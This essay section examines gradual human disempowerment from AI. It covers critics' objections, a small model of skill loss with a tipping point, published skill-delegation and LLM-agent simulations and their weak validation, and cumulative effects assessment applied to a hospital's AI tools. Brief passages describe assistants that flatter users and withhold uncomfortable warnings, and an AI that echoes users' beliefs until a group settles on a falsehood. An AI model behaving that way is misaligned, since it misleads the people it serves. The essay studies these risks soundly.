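*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) gives another reason governments might react too late. In its scenario, whenever officials consider people's economic welfare, they focus on emergency relief for visibly collapsing industries, while the slower loss of people's economic role continues. Elections still take place, but after about thirty years representatives merely approve what algorithms recommend. This is conjecture about a world with AI as capable as people, though the neglect of slow harms is a familiar problem.

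### Resistance, courts and competitors

People who are losing influence may fight to keep it. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for describing only feedback that makes matters worse, as if society were passive. He points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the Hollywood writers who demanded rules on the use of AI when they went on strike in 2023. Today's displaced workers are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising.

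Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global. The United States, the European Union and China regulate AI differently and will probably adopt it at different speeds. If one country delegates too much to AI, others may see the damage and avoid the same mistake.

The criticism is partly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for local recoveries and argues that self-correction weakens as disruptions accumulate. The disagreement is over whether resistance grows faster than the capacity to resist declines. There is some historical support for both sides, since Jedlička accepts that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. He also expects people whose living depends on AI to band together to defend it, so dependency could create opponents of correction as well as supporters.

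Voters, courts and competitors also find some problems easier to correct than others. Voters may react strongly to mass layoffs but hardly notice that reviewers are catching fewer errors. Courts usually need someone who can show a particular injury and its cause, which is difficult when the harm comes from many slightly worse decisions. A competitor that keeps skilled staff may win customers if its service is visibly better, but if customers see only the price, competition will favour the firm that delegates more to AI.

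According to Jedlička, Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI-equipped security forces could contain a revolt. That would make revolt a weaker last resort for people who had already lost their economic and political influence, but the ability to contain a revolt would not explain why those people had failed to use their votes earlier.

### Owners and well-aligned assistants

Davidson accepts that AI may end most wages but doubts that people will lose economic power as a group. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to people who own capital. If the systems earn wages, competition between easily copied systems may push those wages down to what it costs to run them, and governments can tax anything above that. Owners can then pay for the culture and politics they want.

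Only a small fraction of people own much capital, so Davidson expects power to become concentrated in a few people. He guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Someone without capital may feel little difference between a few people holding power and no humans holding it, but spreading ownership would help only in the first case.

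Kulveit replied in the comments on Davidson's essay that property and taxes depend on a state willing to enforce them, so people who live on capital would depend on the state even more than workers do. One of his co-authors argued that a pensioner who loses their pension may starve, while a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living. Kulveit also rejected the idea that paying customers control culture, arguing that culture largely shapes what customers want.

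Well-aligned AI could also strengthen people's position. A leader with a truthful and very capable AI adviser would hear about a coming loss of power in time to prevent it, and ordinary citizens could have assistants that represent their political interests. Davidson adds that a gradual problem leaves time to study it and respond with AI's help, so he thinks it may make sense to leave much of the work until the problem starts to appear.

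Kulveit answers that it matters whom the AI is aligned with. If a government's systems serve the state as an institution, officials may end up approving decisions they no longer make. If the systems serve the president personally, the country is moving towards dictatorship. He compares the officials to the British king, who decides very little although the government still acts in his name.

Another commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and James II lost his throne after defying Parliament. On this view, people with formal power notice when they are losing it and fight to keep it. But later kings gave up much of their remaining power without a war, so a loss of power that begins violently can still end quietly.

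Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own view. In it, customers prefer assistants that flatter them, companies stop offering assistants that are truthful about uncomfortable subjects, and the warnings never come. He found this case more convincing than he had expected, though still not very likely.

The user ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied are mixed evidence for this account. Users tended to approve of conversations with potential for distortion, but did so less often when they seemed to have acted on what was said and regretted it.

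### Earlier technologies

Calculators, power looms and navigation apps all displaced skills, and people remained in charge. That makes it reasonable to doubt that lost skills must lead to lost control. It is a weaker objection to Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument is about people becoming unnecessary. The power loom replaced weavers, but factory owners still needed people to run the factory and buy the cloth, and governments still needed staff.

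The historical record is also subject to survivorship bias. Jedlička, who relies on history more than the other critics do, warns that even if past societies avoided such traps, the next one may not, especially with technology that may outthink people. The history of technology gives reason to expect resistance and adaptation, but it contains no close precedent for a technology that could do nearly all paid work.

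A better test would compare governments that need their citizens' work to different degrees. A state funded mainly by oil, for example, depends less on taxing wages than one without natural resources. The third claim of the disempowerment argument would gain support if such states consistently served their people worse, even where elections were free, and would look weak if voters did equally well in both kinds of state.

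### What "irreversible" requires

All three arguments end in a permanent loss, but even a long-lasting loss can be reversible. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, insist that each step towards catastrophe needs its own evidence. They distinguish between handing important decisions to AI, losing meaningful human influence, and losing every realistic way to regain it. People who have delegated a great deal may still have the right to decide, other systems to switch to, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

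Many accumulated effects probably show hysteresis, which means that undoing the cause does not undo the effect. Hysteresis makes a change hard to reverse, but it does not make the change permanent. If the claims office switches off its AI, it does not get back the 30 people it lost, but it can hire and train replacements, perhaps over several years and at great cost.

The loss would be permanent only if something kept preventing people from reversing it. Nobody might know how to do the work any more, although manuals, records and AI tutors make this unlikely for most skills. It seems more realistic that those who gained from the change would have enough power to prevent its reversal. People might also no longer want their influence back. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes extreme cases in which many delegations, each often rational, erode people's capacity to set goals as well as to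 achieve them. People in that position might never ask for change, even if they could vote freely.

Some people would not regret a lasting loss of human influence. 80,000 Hours mentions futures in which people flourish under benevolent AI, or knowingly hand the future over to it. Davidson thinks it could even be a grave mistake not to give control to aligned AI that decides better than people do. The argument for concern is therefore strongest where people lose influence without intending to and would reject the result if they understood it. 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain how likely any of these scenarios are.

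### Evidence that would change the picture

Some of the premises are open to testing now, at least on a small scale:

| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The four effects form a growing loop | Teams that delegate more catch fewer errors, and then delegate more again | Teams take work back when they discover missed errors |
| Disruptions weaken self-correction | Recovery from similar outages takes longer as AI use grows | Recovery times stay the same or get shorter |
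| Harms from AI multiply each other | Places with two harms fare worse than the sum of each alone would predict | The harms simply add up, or one prompts reforms that reduce the other |
| Institutions serve people less once they need their work less | Displaced workers lose public services and legal protection despite having the vote | They keep both, or win compensation |
| Loss in one area spreads to others | Groups that lose income then lose influence over laws and culture | They use their votes to recover the income |
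| The loss is permanent | Well-funded attempts to restore human control keep failing | Organisations withdraw a system and regain their earlier abilities |

People can discover that a change is hard to reverse only by trying to reverse it, so evidence that the change is permanent would come last. This is a problem with waiting until the harm appears before acting. An organisation can reduce the problem by practising working without the AI while it still has people who remember the old procedure.

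## Simulating accumulation before deployment

An organisation can test whether it can work without its AI system only after adopting it. A simulation allows a rougher test beforehand. Someone writes rules for how skill, trust or market share changes from month to month, and a computer applies them a few hundred times. The outcome depends entirely on the rules, but it can show that several reasonable rules lead to a result nobody wanted.

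Two methods suit this purpose. System dynamics follows totals and averages, while agent-based modelling follows individual people.

### Stocks, flows and loops

In system dynamics, a stock is a quantity that builds up or drains away, and a flow is the rate at which it does so. In the skill equation, skill is a stock, learning is its inflow and forgetting is its outflow. A modeller needs a starting level for each stock, a rate for each flow, and a description of the feedback loops through which a stock changes its own flows.

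A reinforcing loop makes a change grow. For example, as reviewers lose skill, they hand more cases to AI, practise less and lose more skill. A balancing loop works against the change. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026) describes a balancing loop in language: people pick up phrases that AI models favour, but may drop a phrase once others recognise it as typical of AI. Modellers who include only reinforcing loops will tend to overestimate the change.

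One input can affect several flows at once. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm that relies on AI. In the model, when the system is more reliable, workers need their skill less often and have fewer chances to practise it. *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces* (Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia, 2024) borrows ideas from control theory, the engineering of systems that respond to feedback. Its framework helps an assessor trace how a person's reaction to one output influences later outputs.

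### Simulated people

An agent-based model simulates many people, each with their own characteristics and rules. Modellers call these simulated people agents, but they need not involve any AI. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) compares the approach to explaining how a flock of starlings moves as one when each bird responds only to its neighbours. Social scientists have used agent-based models since the early 1970s, when Thomas Schelling modelled how neighbourhoods become segregated.

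In an agent-based model, the modeller has to specify how people differ, how they decide and whom they copy. This takes far more data than a system dynamics model, so an agent-based model is mainly worth using when differences or contacts between people matter.

| Effect | Method that suits it | Main inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | System dynamics for one team, agent-based if teams copy each other | How fast the accepted standard follows practice, and who observes whom |
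| Dependency | System dynamics, or agent-based if people's skills differ widely | Rates of learning and forgetting, and how delegation responds to skill |
| Concentration of influence | Agent-based | Who uses which system, what makes them switch, and how far the systems' errors overlap |
| Weaker oversight | System dynamics | How the share of errors caught changes with workload, practice and past success |

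### A small model with a tipping point

The following model is an illustration with invented rates, not a forecast. It uses the skill equation with r = 0.2 and f = 0.05, but the share of cases that people do themselves, p, now depends on their skill, K. Someone with a skill of 0.75 does three-quarters of the cases and leaves the rest to the AI. People also hand over a further share, c, because it is convenient:

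p = K − c (but never below zero)

Skill stops changing when learning equals forgetting:

0.2·(K − c)·(1 − K) = 0.05·K

Multiplying both sides by 20 and collecting the terms gives

4K² − (3 + 4c)K + 4c = 0

This equation can have two solutions. The larger is a stable level of skill, because after a small setback people still practise enough to recover. The smaller is a threshold below which people do so few cases that they forget faster than they learn, and skill falls to zero.

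| Delegation for convenience (c) | Stable skill | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | None above zero | None |

By the quadratic formula, the equation has real solutions only if 16c² − 40c + 9 is zero or more. It is negative for every c between 0.25 and 2.25, and c can't exceed 1, so skill has no stable level above zero once c passes 0.25. At exactly 0.25, the stable level and the threshold are both 0.50, and any drop below that starts the collapse.

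The first four increases in c reduce skill by only 0.11 points in total, but the next two reduce it to zero. A manager who extrapolated from the first four would expect little further loss.

The collapse also takes time to become obvious. If c rises from 0.25 to 0.30, skill falls from 0.50 to 0.43 in the first year, which might look like a modest loss in a pilot study. After 27 months, people no longer do any cases unaided.

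Suppose the organisation then reduces c to 0.20, where skill used to be stable at 0.64. By this time skill has dropped to about 0.29, just below the threshold of 0.31, so it keeps falling towards zero. Because of this hysteresis, training would have to raise skill to about 0.32 before it could recover on its own. If the organisation had reduced c within about two years of the last increase, skill would still have been above the threshold and would have recovered without training.

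A rule that everyone must do at least 25% of cases themselves prevents the collapse. At c = 0.30, p stays at 0.25 and skill settles at 0.50, where 0.05·(1 − K) = 0.05·K. The rule also works after a collapse, since it makes people practise however little skill they have. With c back at 0.20, ten months under the rule would raise skill from zero to 0.33. The organisation could then drop the rule, though the rest of the recovery would take several years.

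### Which conclusions survive other assumptions

For other rates of learning and forgetting, the highest c at which skill can last is

(1 − √(f/r))²

With f/r = 0.25, this gives 0.25, as before. The tipping point depends only on the ratio of the two rates, although the collapse takes longer if both are low.

The rule for delegation matters even more. In the model above, every 0.1 points of lost skill make people hand over another 10% of cases. A weaker response can be written as

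p = 1 − c − s·(1 − K)

where s is the strength of the response. The original model has s = 1. If s = 0, people hand over the same share whatever their skill. The table shows where two stable levels exist, so that the outcome depends on history, and how far skill falls when c goes beyond that range.

| Assumption | Two stable levels for c between | Skill after the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 and 0.25 | 0 |
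| People forget half as fast | 0 and 0.42 | 0 |
| People forget twice as fast | 0 and 0.09 | 0 |
| Response half as strong (s = 0.5) | 0.50 and 0.54 | 0 |
| People learn a tenth as much from cases they do with AI as from those they do alone | 0.29 and 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Response a quarter as strong or weaker (s ≤ 0.25) | Nowhere | No sudden fall |

A sudden fall occurs in every version except the last. It generally requires s > f/r, so people must respond strongly to their own loss of skill compared with how fast they forget.

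The finding of lasting damage is less robust. If the response is half as strong, or if people learn even a little from the cases they do with AI, returning to c = 0.20 restores skill. The minimum-practice rule helps in every version, but a 25% minimum keeps skill at 0.50 in the original and at only 0.33 if people forget twice as fast.

All these versions treat people as identical. If everyone in an organisation had a c of 0.20, their skill would settle at 0.64. If half had a c of 0.10 and the other half 0.30, the average c would still be 0.20, but the first half would settle at 0.71 and the other half at zero, an average skill of about 0.35. If c varies widely and rises gradually, people pass the tipping point one after another. Average skill then declines smoothly even though each person's skill collapses, so the threshold could be undetectable from average performance.

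### Published models of skill and delegation

Several research groups published more elaborate models of this feedback in 2026. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, Huang and Vishnoi (2026) prove for a related pair of equations that skill has one stable level if people delegate a fixed share of tasks. If people delegate more whenever AI outperforms them, skill has two stable levels, a high one with no delegation and a low one with complete delegation. With more capable AI, people end up at the low level from a wider range of starting points. When Huang and Vishnoi let people learn from the AI's answers, the low level was no longer zero, but skill still had two stable levels.

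*Competitive and Complementary Tools* (Krakauer, 2026) models one person and a tool whose availability runs from 0 to 1. A well-trained person keeps their skill until availability exceeds about 0.87. If their skill collapses, they regain it only if availability drops below about 0.38. A person who never learned the task can't build up skill once availability is above about 0.38. Between those values, a person who learned the task before using the tool can therefore stay skilled while someone else with the same tool never becomes skilled. Krakauer concludes that students should learn to program before they use coding agents.

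Other models simulate a population in which each person decides whether to use AI. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) simulates 4,000 people who tend to copy others who earn more. In the model, people's skills grow when they work without AI and fade when they use it. The value of AI-assisted work falls as more people use AI, because the results look alike.

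Frigerio and colleagues first used equations for the average person, on a scale where an expert's unaided work is worth 1. In this model, the population could get stuck at either high or low AI use if the basic value of AI-assisted work was between 0.33 and 0.92. When each simulated person had their own skill, that range shrank to between 0.79 and 0.96, so the simpler model had greatly overstated how easily a population gets stuck. The range shrank because people who still worked alone were more skilled than average, which gave others more reason to copy them.

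When people in the model kept to their choice for a long time, the population was less likely to get stuck, but it could split into experts and people with hardly any skill, a split that can't be seen in the average. Surprisingly, more varied AI work gave people less reason to abandon AI, and a population that relied on it stopped relying on it only when the value of AI-assisted work fell below 0.65, instead of 0.79.

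In *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, Lambiotte (2026) simulated thousands of people in a closely related model. In one comparison, each population started with 70% of people using AI and an average skill of 0.6. Everyone eventually gave up AI when most people working alone were skilled, but everyone eventually used it when AI users held most of the skill. Skill held by someone working alone influenced the outcome about three times as much as the same amount held by an AI user.

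Lambiotte also simulated a period of low prices, during which AI-assisted work was worth twice as much as before. Every population went back to low AI use after a period of 15 time units, but none did after 17. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, 17 units is roughly four months.

In this model, whether a population that relies on AI can go back depends on how fast people relearn the skill. When they relearned twice as fast, the population could go back while AI-assisted work was worth up to 0.49 of an expert's, instead of 0.32. Faster forgetting did not change that limit, but it made it easier to tip a population into reliance. In the small model above, forgetting matters as much as learning for the tipping point. The results differ because people in the small model respond to their own skill, whereas people in Lambiotte's model copy others.

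In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) simulated 100 people and varied how capable AI was compared with an expert. On a scale where 1 is full skill, people's average skill stayed above 0.80 while AI was less than 80% as capable as the expert, but was only 0.16 when AI was 90% as capable. In the 90% case, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI raised average skill to 0.31, and requiring 40% raised it to 0.53. Park and colleagues correctly describe the 20% rule as preserving 92% more capability, but it still leaves people with less than a third of full skill. As in the work of Frigerio and colleagues, equations for the average person predicted greater losses than the simulation of individuals did, here by 46% to 152%.

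### Language models as simulated people

The simulated people in these models follow simple formulas. Since 2023, researchers have also used language models to play such people, so that they can argue, remember and change their minds in words. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) describes a system that supports up to a million of these simulated people.

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) used this method to study how influence becomes concentrated. A small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, played 100 people with opinions taken from an online debating forum. In each round, these simulated people consulted an authority they believed was an expert, then revised their views. The authority was the same model, summarising what the group already thought. In a run about the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, opinions began in two camps and were almost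 identical after 200 rounds.

Qiu and colleagues also give a mathematical condition for such a loop to go wrong. Let N be the number of people, λ₁ the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. Everyone treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it. The group settles on a false belief if

N·λ₁·λ₂ > 1

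With 100 people, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough to meet the condition. In simulations, groups approached the truth when the product was 0.9 and became certain of something false when it was 1.1. The condition may be harder to meet in large populations than it looks, because an AI system that learns from millions of people will probably give each person very little weight.

How far a belief spreads can also depend on who talks to whom. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026), beliefs reached an average of 67% of a simulated network in which each individual's contacts also knew one another, compared with 43% of a randomly connected one. Once a consensus had formed, it sustained itself (hysteresis). The simulation's rules for adopting and keeping beliefs came from the behaviour of language models, so the findings are about AI agents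 and may not apply to people.

### How far the simulations have been validated

Validation means checking that a model represents the real world well enough for its purpose. Larooij and Törnberg distinguish internal checks, such as changing an input to see whether the result holds, from external ones, such as comparing the model's output with real data. They also distinguish objective checks, which use statistics, from subjective ones, such as asking people whether the simulated behaviour looks realistic.

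| Model | Checks made | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Frigerio and colleagues | Simulated people compared with equations | Any comparison with data |
| Lambiotte | The same, and other rules for copying | Any comparison with data |
| Huang and Vishnoi | Proofs, and many alternative assumptions | Any comparison with data on real learners |
| Krakauer | Published studies, separately for each part of the model | Whether two stable levels exist |
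| Park and colleagues | Published studies and school test scores | Whether a threshold exists |
| Qiu and colleagues | Records of real chatbot conversations | Whether the loop caused the changes found there |

Park and colleagues offer the most data. They fitted their skill equation to 102 average mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, and it accounted for about 95% of the variation. But they measured delegation by each country's internet use instead of letting delegation respond to skill, so the fit did not test the feedback that produces the threshold. They acknowledge that the evidence supports their rates of forgetting but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis. One of those rates comes from the Polish colonoscopy study, where the fall in detection may have had other causes.

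Krakauer rates the evidence as strong that unused skills fade and that reliance leads to more reliance, but as only moderate and indirect that his model's two stable levels exist. He proposes testing this directly by making a tool gradually more available to the same people, then less available, and checking whether their skill returns at the same levels of availability at which it declined. If it returns only at a much lower availability, there is hysteresis.

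Qiu and colleagues looked for their loop in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. As they had predicted, the variety of concepts in users' messages dropped after some new versions were released and stayed lower, but in other cases it increased. Each release also changed what the model could do and possibly who used it, so the drops are at best weak evidence of the loop.

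Larooij and Törnberg reviewed simulations that use language models and found validation generally weak. Many studies relied only on whether the behaviour seemed believable. They argue that language models may worsen the old problems of agent-based modelling, because nobody can fully explain why a model gives a particular answer. A language model may also stereotype the group it is playing, or reproduce an outcome described in its training data.

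Simulated people can seem believable without behaving as real people would. *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (2025) gives the example of two simulated people who end up agreeing, although their survey answers show opposed preferences and little openness to other views. Each step of their conversation looks plausible. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) points out that developers train language models to be more helpful and harmless than people. In the opinion experiment by Qiu and colleagues, 100 agreeable characters might therefore converge even if real people would not. *Too Human to Model* (2025) argues that realistic speech makes it harder to identify which mechanism produced a result, and recommends language models for uses such as role play instead.

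Cross and Haber (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, offer a more careful procedure. They first worked out what their simulated people needed to reproduce the results of known experiments on human cooperation and punishment, then used them to predict what would happen under new conditions. Researchers simulating accumulated effects could first check whether their simulation reproduces the eight-week trial in which quiet persuasion did not build up. If it showed opinions drifting steadily over those eight weeks, there would be little reason to believe its five-year forecast.

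### What a model can and cannot tell an organisation

The inputs are mostly unknown, and taking them from other research is risky. For instance, Krakauer fitted a curve to a meta-analysis of unused skills and found that half of the eventual loss in cognitive skills occurs within about 48 days. That is roughly 35% a month, seven times the forgetting rate in the small model. If the small model used that rate and kept its rate of learning, nobody in it could keep any skill, even without delegating for convenience. But the fitted loss levels off, whereas skill in the small model can fade to zero, so the two rates describe different processes.

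People may also change their behaviour because of the forecast. If a team reads that its skills will collapse within three years and starts weekly practice, the collapse won't happen and the forecast will look mistaken. A forecast can also help cause what it predicts, since trainees who hear that AI will soon do all the work may not bother to learn it. A forecast is therefore easier to test if it is conditional, for example on nobody practising without the system.

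A model's results also tend to reflect the assumptions built into it. The small model produces a collapse to zero largely because of the assumption that people with little skill do no cases. Running it a thousand times with different rates would not test that assumption. Larooij and Törnberg note that different rules for individuals can produce the same overall pattern, so even a model that matches the data may do so for the wrong reason.

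For these reasons, a model is a poor guide to when a collapse will happen, but it can show which quantities an organisation should measure. In the small model, these are s, how strongly delegation responds to lost skill, and f/r, the speed of forgetting relative to learning. Huang and Vishnoi suggest estimating people's skill by giving them randomly chosen tasks to do alone, and estimating delegation from the share of tasks they hand to AI. Repeating both measurements over time shows how each responds to the other.

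An organisation can also use a model to work out how precise its measurements have to be. Suppose its c is 0.20 and its staff respond as in the original version, with s = 1. Skill can then last if f/r is below about 0.31, according to the tipping-point formula. If the organisation measures f/r as between 0.10 and 0.20, it is below the threshold, as far as the model can be trusted. If the measured range is 0.25 to 0.40, it includes the threshold, so the organisation needs better measurements or a rule about minimum practice before it delegates any more.

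## Assessing cumulative effects before approval: the environmental procedure applied to AI

A simulation can suggest how much delegation an organisation can tolerate, but someone must still decide whether to approve the next AI system. Environmental regulators have faced similar decisions since the 1970s. If a regulator approves twenty factories on a river because each does little damage alone, together they may kill the river. Cumulative effects assessment is a procedure for preventing this. Assessors judge a project together with all other pressures on the thing to be protected, which they call the valued component.

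For AI, the valued component could be a skill, such as how well radiologists read scans without AI. Suppose a hospital group already uses five AI tools to help its radiologists and is considering a sixth, which marks suspicious spots on CT scans of the lungs. The hospital group and its numbers are invented.

### The American definition and what became of it

Since 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) has required US federal agencies to assess environmental effects before major decisions such as licensing a railway. According to the International Association for Impact Assessment's *Cumulative Effects Assessment and Management*, the term "cumulative effects" first appeared in 1973, in guidelines from the Council on Environmental Quality, which advises the president. The Council's binding regulations, issued in 1978, defined a cumulative impact as the combined result of an action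 and other past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, whoever undertakes them. Such an impact can come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions taking place over time".

Canada has required assessment of cumulative effects since 1995. Its current law covers a project's effects in combination with those of other past and future physical activities. The Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Policy Framework for Assessing Cumulative Effects under the Impact Assessment Act* (2023) explains that "effects" include changes to the environment and to health, social and economic conditions. A profession's loss of skill might therefore count as an effect, but buying the software that led to it would hardly count as a physical activity.

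The American definition was removed in 2020, and a 2022 rule restored it, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 1977 order that had required the Council to issue regulations. The Council concluded that it no longer had the authority to bind other agencies, so it withdrew all its NEPA regulations that spring. It confirmed the withdrawal in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026).

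In May 2025 the Supreme Court also narrowed what the law itself requires, in a case about a railway in Utah's Uinta Basin. It held that the licensing board did not have to consider upstream and downstream projects separate from the railway in time or place (SCOTUSblog, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*). Kranz and Perls (2025), in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, add that agencies need not analyse separate projects outside their control.

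The Council's current guidance, *Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act* (Scarlett, 2025), confirms that agencies may still study other projects if this helps them decide. The Department of the Interior (2026) gives its staff the same option in a handbook. The department has dropped its requirement for cumulative analysis, along with more than 80% of its earlier NEPA regulations, according to *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* (Sabin Center for Climate Change Law, 2026).

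American agencies can therefore still add up the pressures on a river, but the government-wide rule that required them to do so no longer exists. The official reasons for removing it concerned legal authority and delay, and neither is a reason to doubt that effects accumulate. If the hospital group followed the Court's approach, it could treat its five existing tools as separate projects and leave them out of its assessment.

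### Starting from the thing protected

An ordinary review starts from a project and assesses its effect on a valued component of the environment, while a cumulative review starts from the component and assesses the combined effect of all human activities on it. For example, *The Impotence of Cumulative Effects Assessment in Canada* (Duinker and Greig, 2006) explains that assessors can't tell whether a moose population will survive logging if they ignore hunting.

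They also describe a stream whose fish are unharmed as long as 30% of the water remains. One project would take 40% of the flow and another 35%. Neither project alone would harm the fish, but together they would take 75% of the flow, with devastating results. A reviewer who stops after finding a project harmless by itself would approve both.

The hospital group could make this mistake with the lung tool. A review of the tool alone would check whether it is accurate, whether it protects patients' data and whether radiologists can overrule it. A thorough reviewer might also ask whether radiologists would lose skill. The tool covers 15% of the group's scans, so they would still read the other 85% unaided. Their skill would settle at 0.77 instead of 0.80, using the earlier skill equation and its invented rates (0.2 for learning and 0.05 for forgetting), and the reviewer would reasonably approve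 the tool.

According to the International Association for Impact Assessment's *Cumulative Effects Assessment* (2017), assessors should judge a project's effects "in addition to" those of other actions, not "compared to" them. The supplier might add that the lung tool covers fewer scans than the chest X-ray tool the group bought years ago, but the radiologists' skill depends on how many scans the tools cover in total.

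### A cumulative review of the sixth tool

The group first chooses its valued components. Canadian assessors introduced this step in the early 1980s because earlier studies had tried to cover every environmental value and examined few of them properly. The choice depends on people's values, so those affected should take part. Patients may care most about what happens when the system fails, and trainees about whether they will learn to read scans. The group might also include the number of cancers found, which the tool could increase.

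Next, the review sets boundaries in space and time. If radiologists move between the group's hospitals, the review should cover all of them. It might also cover hospitals outside the group, because a group that plans to replace lost skills by hiring needs radiologists elsewhere to have kept theirs. The period reviewed should start before the first tool was introduced and end after the sixth is retired. The International Association for Impact Assessment recommends including a project's decommissioning, which for an AI tool is when radiologists would have to work without it.

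The hospital group then lists everything else that affects the skill. Canadian assessors must include future activities that are certain, such as those for which the developer has a permit or has applied for one. They should generally include activities that are reasonably foreseeable, such as those for which the developer has announced a plan to apply. A tool would count as certain if the group had signed a contract for it, and as reasonably foreseeable if it appeared in a published budget.

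| Pressure | Share of scans that radiologists no longer read unaided |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray tool | 20% |
| Fracture tool | 10% |
| Mammography tool | 10% |
| Ultrasound tool | 10% |
| Stroke tool | 5% |
| Outside firm that reads scans overnight | 10% |
| Lung tool (proposed) | 15% |
| Prostate tool (in next year's budget) | 10% |

The outside firm uses no AI, but it leaves the group's radiologists with less practice, just as an AI tool does. An inventory of AI systems would leave the firm out.

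The fourth step is to establish a baseline. Sutherland, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *A Pragmatic Approach for Developing Landbase Cumulative Effects Assessments*, warn that a current baseline can understate damage in places that people have already changed a great deal. For some of their measures of a Canadian forest, they instead simulated the land without development. The group can measure its radiologists' current skill, but it would similarly want to know how well they read scans before they had the first tool.

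If nobody tested the radiologists then, the group should still keep the subject in its assessment. Under the Canadian Environmental Assessment Agency's *Assessing Cumulative Environmental Effects under the Canadian Environmental Assessment Act, 2012* (2018), assessors who lack data can use figures from comparable places, do new studies, or infer from existing knowledge, provided they record the uncertainty. The group could test radiologists at a similar hospital that uses no AI.

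To trace causes, the group works out how each pressure affects the skill. Here, radiologists read fewer scans unaided, so they get less practice. When two tools mark the same scan, a radiologist loses only one chance to practise, so the group must not count it twice. The group should also compare radiologists' skill on scans with and without a tool. If skill has declined equally on both, something else may be responsible, such as a heavier workload.

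The skill equation then gives these results:

| Situation | Scans read unaided | Skill in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| No tools and no outside firm | 100% | 0.80 |
| Lung tool alone | 85% | 0.77 |
| Five tools and the outside firm | 35% | 0.58 |
| The same, plus the lung tool | 20% | 0.44 |
| The same, plus the prostate tool | 10% | 0.29 |

The lung tool lowers skill by 0.03 if it comes first, but by 0.14 if it comes after the other pressures. This difference depends on the equation, because if skill fell in proportion to lost practice, the tool would lower it by the same amount whenever it arrived. The total loss could still become unacceptable.

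The group now needs a threshold. Suppose it decides that skill must not fall below 0.50, the level it thinks its emergency departments would need during a long system failure. Under the equation, radiologists have that level of skill if they read 25% of scans unaided. The lung tool would take their skill below the threshold, and the prostate tool would lower it further.

The group could change the project. If radiologists read a third of the lung scans without the tool, the unaided share would be 25% and skill would settle at exactly 0.50. Alternatively, the group could end the overnight contract and read those scans itself, which would raise the share to 30% and skill to 0.55. Doing both would also leave room for the prostate tool. A review of the lung tool alone would not have identified ending the contract as a remedy, because it would not have covered the contract. The supplier could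 not have ended the contract itself. In such cases, Canadian guidance advises the developer to identify who has the power to act.

The last step is follow-up, to check whether the predictions were accurate and the remedies worked. The group should decide before approval who will retest the radiologists and who must act on the results.

### How the method has fared

By 2006, Duinker and Greig had spent some two decades teaching, reviewing and carrying out cumulative assessments. They concluded that the assessments Canada was producing did more harm than good, because the public might believe that somebody was protecting the valued components. Their judgment comes from career experience, not from a formal review of cases. They describe six failings, and AI has a likely equivalent of each:

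| Failing | In Canada | Likely equivalent with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scale | A developer seeking approval for one project had to assess a whole region's pressures | A supplier has to study every other system its customers use |
| Focus on approval | Developers did as little as would get them a permit | Suppliers fill in a form |
| Unknown thresholds | Assessors often assumed that there was no threshold | Nobody knows how much practice a skill needs |
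| Separate treatment | Cumulative effects got a token chapter after the main analysis | They get an annex to the safety file |
| Poor understanding | Few assessors could analyse how several pressures interact | Reviewers know how to test models but not how to study institutions |
| Neglected future | Assessors looked a few years ahead at one "most likely" course of development | Reviewers assume that today's tools will stay as they are |

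Duinker and Greig cite a 2001 review by Baxter and colleagues that supports parts of this account. The review covered 12 Canadian assessments and found that they differed too little from ordinary ones, that their scope was inadequate, and that their analysis and follow-up were weak. The sample is small, however, and predates much of the guidance now in use.

Some of the problems have lasted. Sutherland and colleagues still described thresholds as a major scientific challenge in 2022. The Canadian guidance of 2018 recommends first examining a project in isolation, then assessing cumulative effects mainly on the components that the project itself affects. The 2023 framework includes such effects however small they are. But a project that takes 40% of a stream's water and has no predicted effect on the fish could still be left out of the cumulative assessment, unless the assessors also treat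 the water itself as a valued component or the public raises concerns.

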